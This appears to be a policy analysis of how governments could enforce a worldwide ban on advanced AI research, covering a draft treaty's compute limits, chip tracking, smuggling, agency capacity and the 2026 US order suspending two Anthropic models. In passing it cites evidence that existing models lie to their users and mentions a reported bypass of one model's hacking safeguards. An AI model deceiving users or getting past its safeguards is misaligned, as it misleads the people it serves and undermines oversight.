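Evidence from the four regimes supports each side in different cases. States are often unable to enforce a ban that requires ordinary administrative work. Several African members of the Biological Weapons Convention have asked for help carrying it out at home, according to UNODA. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* describes a $4.5 million project, running from 2026 to 2029, that offers legal advice and training to states in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Threatening these governments with sanctions would not give them more lawyers to do this work.

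After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's economy collapsed, and it told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it could not end CFC production by the treaty's 1996 deadline. The members restricted Russia's CFC exports, while foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories. Production stopped in 2000.

Money and training did little where leaders wanted the banned weapon. Iraq used its many trained engineers to build its secret nuclear programme. North Korea accepted fuel oil under the 1994 deal but also pursued enrichment. Aid can even help an unwilling state break the ban, because the skills needed to account for nuclear material are also useful for making it. Detection and penalties are the better response to such states, provided that the penalty outweighs the gain from cheating and other states are prepared to impose it.

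A single country can lack both the will and the capacity to enforce a ban, or move from one problem to the other. In the CFC-11 case, China's central government had the means to act, but some firms were breaking a law that local officials had failed to enforce. Syria's previous government did not want to give up its chemical weapons. The government that replaced it in December 2024 has promised to destroy what remains, so the obstacle is now more practical. The new government has to find and secure old sites in a country damaged by civil war. The OPCW created a special fund for this mission with about €440,000 from its own budget and expects voluntary contributions to cover most of the cost.

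Other states often have to guess whether a government is unable to comply with a ban or unwilling to. Concealment is a useful clue, because a government that merely lacks inspectors has little reason to build false walls or invent a story about contaminated meat. A state that can't comply will also usually welcome experts who offer to help count its material, while one that is hiding something has a reason to keep them out. Neither clue is certain. Officials worried about their careers may hide an honest failure, and a state that fears attack may refuse visitors who could pass the locations of its sites to an enemy.

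A powerful state may escape a penalty even when others correctly identify its violation. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council investigation of Sverdlovsk, and it had enough nuclear weapons to rule out the use of force against it. By contrast, members of the Montreal Protocol could restrict Russia's exports in the 1990s because Russia had no veto under the protocol and needed foreign money to close its plants.

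## What would a global ban on AI research require governments to do?

To ban AI research worldwide, governments would have to find large machines, as China did with cryptocurrency mines, and check one another's declarations, as nuclear inspectors do. They would also have to restrict what scientists study, even when they don't need public money.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a 15-article draft treaty for such a ban. The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. They think the ban might have to last for decades, and they accept that governments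 do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### How much training would remain legal

The draft limits the number of calculations in a training run, the process in which a computer adjusts a model's internal settings until the model performs well. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. Compute is a substitute that inspectors can measure. The main limits are:

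- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers have to submit their code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to agree in writing before training starts.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect. Officials could make exceptions for uses they consider safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

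Many developers have already trained models above the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a new one on the same scale.

The draft also limits how many chips anyone can keep without declaring them. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The time a training run takes is:

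time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per chip per second)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training. The table shows what this rate implies for clusters (groups of chips) and the draft's timetable for registering them.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
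| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Owners would have to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one.

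### Who would run the agreement

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to consent to any decision, and they would fund the regular budget. A technical body under the Council would track chips, inspect data centres and classify research. Its director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

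Giving two countries control allows quick decisions but weakens the inspection system. A member that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

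The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run their own checks, using their intelligence agencies and all the technical body's data. If the United States vetoed an inspection of a site in Texas, Chinese satellites could still photograph it, but Chinese inspectors could not go inside, and the refusal itself might make China suspicious enough to leave.

### The American and British bills

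National governments would do much of the work, because each member would have to enforce the ban at home. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the U.S. Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

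The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define superintelligence by what a system can do. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their press release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses only "exceeds". A system that only matched human abilities would be illegal under the first definition and possibly legal under the second.

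Neither document gives a compute threshold, so the department would have to judge capabilities directly, which is difficult before a system exists. The bill also bans certain warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that existing models lie to their users, so a broad reading of that rule could cover products now on sale.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company.

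The bill is unlikely to pass soon. When the sponsors unveiled it, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-majority Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed his own bill, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

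### Five administrative tasks

An international agreement of this kind would give officials five main tasks. The table lists them with the closest models that Scher and colleagues identify.

| Task | What officials would do | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Record the location, type and serial numbers of every large cluster | Declarations of missiles and warheads under arms treaties |
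| Watch factories | Follow each new AI chip from production to installation | Inspectors at the gates of former missile factories |
| Inspect data centres | Check that chips are not doing banned training | Resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants |
| Find undeclared sites | Combine satellite images, sales records and informants | Intelligence gathering and challenge inspections |
| License or prohibit research | Classify projects, question researchers and punish violations | Secrecy rules for nuclear weapons design |

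Owners would start the registration process by reporting their own chips. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction, because someone could otherwise report a working chip as scrap. The largest data centres could remain in place under their existing owners. Smaller clusters might have to move to a monitored building, where their owners could still use them over the internet.

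The main text of the draft gives countries 120 days to register and move all these clusters, but its appendix allows two years for those with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The longer period looks more realistic because many universities and small companies might own clusters of that size.

Chip factories are easier to watch because there are so few. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A factory whose output officials could not track would have to stop making AI chips. But China is developing its own supply chain, so monitoring TSMC and its suppliers would not be enough.

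Inspectors at data centres would have to distinguish training from inference (running existing models), which would remain legal. Training generally requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips. They could also measure electricity use, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether it produces the same results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

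Secure monitoring devices on the chips could eventually replace many of these inspectors. Scher and colleagues think such devices would take two to five years to develop. If a ban began sooner, governments would have to keep people on site around the clock or make sure the chips stayed idle.

### Three ways for chips to escape control

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined whether measures like these would keep working as the amount of compute needed for a violation fell. (A GPU is the type of chip that developers most often use for AI.) They divide enforcement into three sub-problems:

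- Preventing escape from the control regime means making sure that known, monitored sites do not carry out banned work.
- Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition means making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites.
- Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

Each measure has an enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold or equivalent metric at which it stops being effective. Suppose satellites can find a site with 10,000 chips but not one with 1,000. They are useful if a dangerous training run needs 50,000 chips. If better training methods reduce the requirement to 1,000, satellites have passed their breaking point.

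Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two sub-problems to remain manageable at low thresholds, because governments have a drastic last resort for each. They can cut the power to a monitored data centre and halt production at chip factories. Small secret factories might become useful if the threshold fell far enough, but they would still be easier to find than the small data centres they supplied.

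This conclusion concerns only what is technically possible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles, ordinary consumer chips, and how China and the United States would each check that the other was enforcing the rules honestly. Shutting down a data centre that also served hospitals and banks would be very disruptive, so the last resort may be less dependable than it sounds.

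Officials can't switch off a site they don't know about. If they controlled all new chips, the stock of chips at hidden sites would stop growing, and most AI chips have a useful life of only a few years. Searching for hidden sites would therefore matter most at the start of an agreement. But eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared put more emphasis on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones or controlling new chips.

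### What satellites and sales records can find

The best public evidence on locating chips comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch identified facilities housing about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 percent. Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite images. A government could find more, because Epoch looked only for very large sites and could not demand records.

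Epoch had more success identifying the chips' owners, and traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to specific companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belonged to small known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

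Most of that million are probably used for ordinary commercial work. Smugglers may have handled some of them, since Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. A thousand chips, or 0.1% of the million, could reach the draft's upper limit in 12 days.

Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of electricity, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Sites of this size need large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container and need no equipment that would stand out from above.

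The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish exactly where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Scher and colleagues similarly think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, that clusters of 1,000 are uncertain, and that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult.

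Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power used by about 100 H100s. Millions of other businesses use that much electricity, so a search based on power use alone would produce a huge number of false leads.

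These results mostly concern sites that nobody was trying to hide. Concealment weakens every signal, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site near the top of that range would still be difficult to hide, because it would need a lot of power and many staff, any of whom might report it.

### Why hidden sites become harder to find

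The amount of compute needed for a given result falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that it falls to a third each year:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, a project that requires 100,000 H100s today would need about 10,000 in two years, 1,000 in four years and 100 in a little over six. The site it needs would shrink from one that satellites can easily see to one that fits in a container. More efficient chips would shorten this period, because the same computing power would need less space and electricity.

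The fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given quality would also undermine a fixed legal limit. In a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP could produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen H100s can complete the smaller run in a week, and their owner would not have to declare them. The technical body could lower the limits, but it would then have to watch many more people.

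The 2024 estimate is an average of past progress, so the actual rate could be quite different. A single invention can bring a sudden jump. Ho and others estimated that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Some improvements also have different effects at different scales. If the largest gains appear only in very large training runs, small hidden sites would benefit less than the average suggests.

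It is also unclear how much compute a dangerous system would take, so nobody can say when searches for hidden sites would stop working. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with upper limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁴, a site with 1,000 H100s could break the rule within two weeks, and satellites may well miss it. At 10²⁷, even 10,000 H100s would need more than three years. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits models that the stricter draft would ban as too dangerous.

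This is the main argument for banning some research as well as large training runs. If researchers stopped finding better methods, the compute requirement would stop falling and searching for large sites would remain useful. If a ban slowed progress to a tenth of its previous pace, the number of H100s a project needed would take about 21 years, instead of two, to fall from 100,000 to 10,000.

### Which research would be illegal?

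The draft covers research on four subjects:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI
- ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites
- the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

This line would often be hard to draw. Suppose a hospital scientist finds a way to train a model for reading X-rays with a tenth of the usual data. The project is medical, but the same method might make a general-purpose model much cheaper to train. Neither the scientist nor an official would necessarily know this when the work began.

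The draft creates a middle category for doubtful cases. A research division would class restricted work as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled projects could continue under supervision. The division could also answer researchers' questions and change the boundaries as the field developed. Writing such rules could take a long time, as it did for the much smaller field of dangerous pathogen research.

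Some vagueness in the ban's wording is probably unavoidable. A narrow rule against today's methods would encourage researchers to look for other ways to get the same result. A broad rule could discourage harmless work, because cautious universities would stop anything that might attract an investigation.

### How inspectors could check on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft agreement's lead author, examines this problem in more detail. It leaves open which research governments should ban and lists 28 measures for checking whether people comply, including interviews, search warrants, whistleblower programmes and automated reviews of computer code. Some of the measures would need several more years of development.

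Monitoring compute would help inspectors only up to a point. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. The draft would let people keep twice that much without declaring it, so people could run many useful experiments on legal hardware.

People in the industry report, however, that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at a larger scale. A secret research group would therefore want to test its best ideas on a big cluster, where inspectors would be more likely to notice. Inspectors who reviewed the code for every large training run could also spot an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. This check would not help if the group had a large hidden cluster of its own.

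People may be easier to track than experiments. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge. That is far more than any agency could interview, but few of them could advance the frontier without help.

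Governments could ask the most experienced researchers where they work and what they are working on. They could also place permanent auditors in companies that used to build frontier AI. Scher suggests rewards for whistleblowers, based on an American programme for reporting financial fraud that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret project would need some skilled staff, any of whom could expose it.

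Former AI researchers would also need other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries paid its weapons scientists to work on civilian projects, partly to keep them from selling their knowledge abroad. AI researchers are much better paid than those scientists were, so a similar programme would cost more per person, but it might still be cheaper than monitoring them.

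A ban could reduce research even if inspectors caught few people, because most scientists do not want to break the law and most investors would not fund an illegal project. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. The figure also does not account for a government that secretly orders the research itself, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

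### Free speech and the limits on monitoring

The draft would forbid people to conduct, publish or teach prohibited research. In the United States, the limits on publishing and teaching would raise questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

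The courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but similar information appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court.

Computer code has caused similar disputes. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the source code of one such program was protected speech, though it later withdrew the decision to rehear the case. A limit on large training runs would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing ideas, because it would regulate what people do with machines.

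Governments would also find it harder to impose secrecy on AI than on nuclear weapons. The US government developed the first atomic bomb in its own closed laboratories, while AI researchers have published their methods for years and thousands of people already know them.

Countries with weaker protections for speech could silence researchers more easily. Their compliance would not necessarily be easier to verify, because people who cannot criticise their government may also be afraid to report a secret laboratory. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad, but they would first have to leave the country.

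Scher warns that governments could use some of the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He proposes that automated systems review code and alert a human only when they find a possible violation. This would expose less private information, but inspectors would have to trust a system that can make mistakes and that a skilled programmer might fool.

### When AI systems do the research

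Monitoring researchers is useful only while AI research depends on them. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they were not sure that existing models could do enough research to speed up progress much. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect.

This would remove one of the main obstacles to a secret project. A company that needs 200 experts has to recruit them, pay them and trust them to keep quiet, and their former colleagues may notice that they have left. Someone with a sufficiently capable model can run many copies of it instead. The project would still need chips to run the model and test its ideas, but Scher thinks smaller models may be able to do useful research on consumer hardware.

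In one respect, AI systems would be easier to police than people. Inspectors could read everything a model writes on a monitored chip without raising the same objections as reading a scientist's private messages. Many AI companies already scan conversations for banned uses, such as help with biological weapons, and they could add AI research to the list. But users might disguise their requests, and scanning wouldn't provide much assurance unless it covered nearly all the relevant chips.

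Another option is to allow chips to run only approved models. Officials would first have to establish that a model could not do banned research, but current tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. The chips would also need a way to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent is the software that media companies use to stop people from copying films and music, and that software has a poor record.

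Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by imposing a ban before models can do the research themselves. If they waited until such a model had spread, they would have to control every chip that could run it, including chips too old or too few to train anything dangerous from scratch.

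## Do governments have the money, staff and powers for it today?

No government has an agency whose job is to stop AI research. Several have agencies that do related work, such as policing chip exports, testing models or regulating AI products. Most of these agencies are far too small for the five tasks a ban would create, but governments have strong legal powers over companies within their borders. The United States used one of those powers in June 2026 to take two leading models out of service within hours.

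### The agencies that come closest

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips and investigates illegal exports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the same department, tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work. The EU AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The table gives approximate figures for the two European bodies.

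| Agency | Latest known budget | Staff | Closest task under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (US) | $235 million a year, including $122 million for enforcement | 299 enforcement positions | Tracking chips |
| CAISI (US) | $10–11 million a year | Enough money for about 30 | Judging what models can do |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | Judging what models can do |
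| AI Office (EU) | €46.5 million to set it up | Over 125 | Supervising developers |

GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that funded positions at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions, but Congress provided about $68 million less.

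The bureau requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The House spending bill would grant the full amount, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The House Appropriations Committee announced that it had approved the bill 32 to 28 in May 2026, but the Senate also has to agree before the bureau gets the money.

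The head of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, argued that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But even the 669 enforcement positions he requested would have to cover all controlled American products, including aircraft parts and software as well as AI chips.

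### A testing centre without a permanent leader

Enforcing a ban that depends on what AI systems can do, like the one Sanders and Casar propose, would require officials to test models themselves. CAISI is the main American body with this skill. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a plan for CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027.

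IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI plan. A minimal version would need $26 million. IFP put the full cost of a technical employee at around $350,000 a year, including office costs and equipment. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, even if CAISI bought no computing time. IFP's estimate covers testing, standards and advice, so inspectors for a ban would cost extra.

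The centre has also been unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported in November that a new director lost the job within days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its test results. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

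Moving the centre closer to the president could bring it more influence and money, but could also make its findings less independent. Other countries would have to rely on those findings to know whether American companies were obeying a ban. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, the Commerce Department can reorganise the centre as it likes.

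### How many chips do smugglers get past export controls?

US export controls are the closest existing test of whether officials can keep track of AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have responded by buying the chips through companies in other countries. No customs office records the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate their number from indirect evidence.

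In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because it rests on scattered reports of sales and on judgements about how much trade those reports missed. Scher and colleagues' figure of 100,000 to 1 million H100s covers all chips smuggled so far, so it is compatible with Grunewald and Fist's estimate for one year.

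In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. It found servers with eight chips selling for almost $490,000, about 50 percent more than in the United States. At that price, $1 billion would buy around 16,000 chips, or 65,000 a year if the trade continued at the same rate.

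Court cases provide firmer evidence but cover only the smugglers whom investigators have caught. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants a larger budget for BIS, cites Justice Department cases involving billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that shell companies sent to China. These prosecutions are hard to reconcile with the May 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief executive that there was no evidence of diversion.

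Leakage on this scale would defeat the strictest proposals for a ban. Smugglers with 140,000 chips could supply 140 clusters of 1,000, each able to exceed the draft treaty's upper training limit within two weeks. Officials would have had to stop more than 99 percent of that traffic to keep the annual leak below 1,000 chips. A ban with a higher compute threshold could withstand much more smuggling, since a project that needed 100,000 chips would have to collect most of the smuggled supply in one place.

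Export controls are an imperfect test. They let companies sell the same chips in most of the world, so smugglers have many lawful sellers to buy from. Under the draft treaty, officials would track every chip from the factory to a monitored building, which would make a missing one easier to notice. The Chinese government also has little reason to help enforce American controls, but if it signed the treaty, it would have agreed to enforce it. But a worldwide ban would also make unregistered chips much scarcer, so smugglers could charge more for them.

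### Prosecutions and the price of getting caught

Authorities in the United States and Singapore brought several large cases in 2025 and 2026:

- Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. They had allegedly misled the suppliers about who would use them.
- In November 2025 American prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports that included 400 Nvidia A100 chips. The defendants had allegedly used a company that claimed to deal in property.
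- The next month, prosecutors in Texas announced guilty pleas by a company and its owner in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.
- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers through Southeast Asia in what Kessler calls a multi-billion-dollar scheme.

In the New York case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers in a warehouse so that auditors would count them in place of the real ones, which had already gone to China. An inspector who only counted servers would miss this. Checking serial numbers would help, but making each chip perform a calculation that only a working chip could complete might be safer.

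BIS has few people abroad who could do such checks. It had 12 export control officers overseas at the time of the hearing covered in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials abroad, according to Kessler, who wanted 65. These officials can visit a foreign warehouse only if that country's government allows it.

Penalties have risen faster than staff. Kessler testified that BIS imposed $324 million in monetary penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Part of the increase could come from old investigations that happened to end in the same year. The three settlements he highlighted had little to do with smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking machines, Cadence paid $95 million over design software, and Bosch paid $36 million over car software and small electronic parts.

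Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Penalties in 2025 were more than twice the enforcement unit's 2026 budget, but that reflects the average return on enforcement spending, and an additional agent may bring in much less. Many smugglers operate through shell companies with almost no assets, so they can't pay the large fines that large companies can. Revenue from fines would also eventually fall if the new agents deterred violations.

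The deterrence condition explains why smugglers are harder to deter than large companies. Suppose a smuggler buys $10 million worth of servers and resells them in China for 50 percent more, a gain of $5 million. BIS can impose a penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $20 million. The smuggler should stop if the chance of paying it is above 5 ÷ 20, or 25 percent. But if he operates through a shell company that has only $5 million, even a certain penalty would only cancel the gain. American law also provides for up to 20 years in prison, but that does little to deter an organiser who stays in a country that will not extradite him.

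The rules have changed repeatedly, which makes them harder to enforce. In May 2025 the government dropped a planned system of worldwide limits on chip exports, and in January 2026 it began to consider licences for selling China the H200, a powerful chip it had previously kept from the country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026. Agents can spend years building a case over a chip that companies may later be able to export with a licence.

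### Why company spending is a poor yardstick

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), lists private investment that "dwarfs state capacity" among the barriers to global agreement. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, mostly on AI infrastructure. That is almost 6,000 times what BIS has for enforcement, and Alphabet and Amazon later raised their plans.

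This ratio is weak evidence about whether a ban is enforceable, because closing a building costs much less than constructing it. Sichuan did not need to spend as much as its cryptocurrency mines were worth to have power companies disconnect them.

A rough calculation of what inspectors would cost gives a better idea of the gap. Suppose one American and one Chinese inspector were on duty day and night at each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Each post takes about five employees to fill around the clock, so every site would need ten. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee, the total would be:

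- 335 sites × 10 employees × $350,000 = about $1.2 billion a year
- 1,325 sites × 10 employees × $350,000 = about $4.6 billion a year

Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. It is about 38 times BIS's enforcement budget, so existing agencies are much too small, but a group of rich countries could easily afford the difference. The calculation excludes the search for hidden sites, which would cost far more per site found, and the tax revenue and economic growth that countries would lose under a ban.

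Company wealth does affect enforcement in other ways. Even a certain fine of $252 million will not deter a company that expects to gain $10 billion from an illegal model. Wealthy companies can also hire lawyers to delay a case and lobbyists to weaken the law before it passes. But a company with $50 billion invested in a few data centres cannot easily hide or move them, and a government that can seize the chips can impose a much larger penalty than any fine BIS has imposed.

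### Finding people who know what to look for

Hiring may be harder than raising the money. Enforcement would need about 3,350 inspectors under one version of the calculation and 13,250 under the other, while the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Most inspectors would need less skill than those staff, because reading an electricity meter or checking a seal takes only modest training. But some would have to recognise a disguised training run or judge whether a new method could improve general-purpose models.

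Governments pay these specialists much less than companies do. IFP used a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, as its midpoint for technical staff. The best-known AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. IFP notes that federal agencies can exceed the normal limit for senior researchers under special hiring rules. Britain has recruited people from leading companies for its AI Security Institute by offering early access to unreleased models and higher salaries than most civil servants receive.

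A ban might make recruitment easier, because it would put many AI researchers out of work. They would know how companies train models and where a violation might be hidden. But they might also want the ban to fail so that they could return to their old jobs, and an agency would therefore need to check their work. It would also need time to train them, and the Prohibition service shows the risks of filling thousands of enforcement jobs quickly and cheaply.

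### What governments have already halted

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

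National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Commerce Department's action the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The department needed no new law because export rules already treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company said the danger was minor, though it had a commercial interest in saying so.

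Enforcing the order cost almost nothing. Both models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so officials did not have to find any users. Although the order restricted foreigners, it took the models away from Americans too. It did not forbid Anthropic to train new models, but keeping foreign employees away from the existing ones could have slowed its research. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the interruption to that line of models lasted less than 12 weeks.

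Italy had used privacy law to similar effect in 2023. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country at the end of March. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. As in the American case, a few officials could stop a product quickly because a single company ran it. Neither order could have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

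Governments can also slow the construction of data centres by withholding permission to connect to the public power grid. Officials can do this without proving that a data centre's owner plans anything dangerous. Texas, one of the main places where companies are building data centres, has paused grid approvals for new ones. A 2025 Texas law had already set special rules for customers that use 75 megawatts or more, and it lets the grid operator cut off newly connected ones in an emergency. But a pause on approvals leaves existing data centres running, and a determined developer can generate electricity on site with gas turbines.

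Singapore's experience suggests that a longer pause could push construction abroad. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, mainly because of their demand for power and land, and did not accept new proposals until 2022. Many developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. The same kind of displacement followed China's ban on cryptocurrency mining. Such displacement is one reason a regional halt is weak evidence that a government could reduce the world's total computing power.

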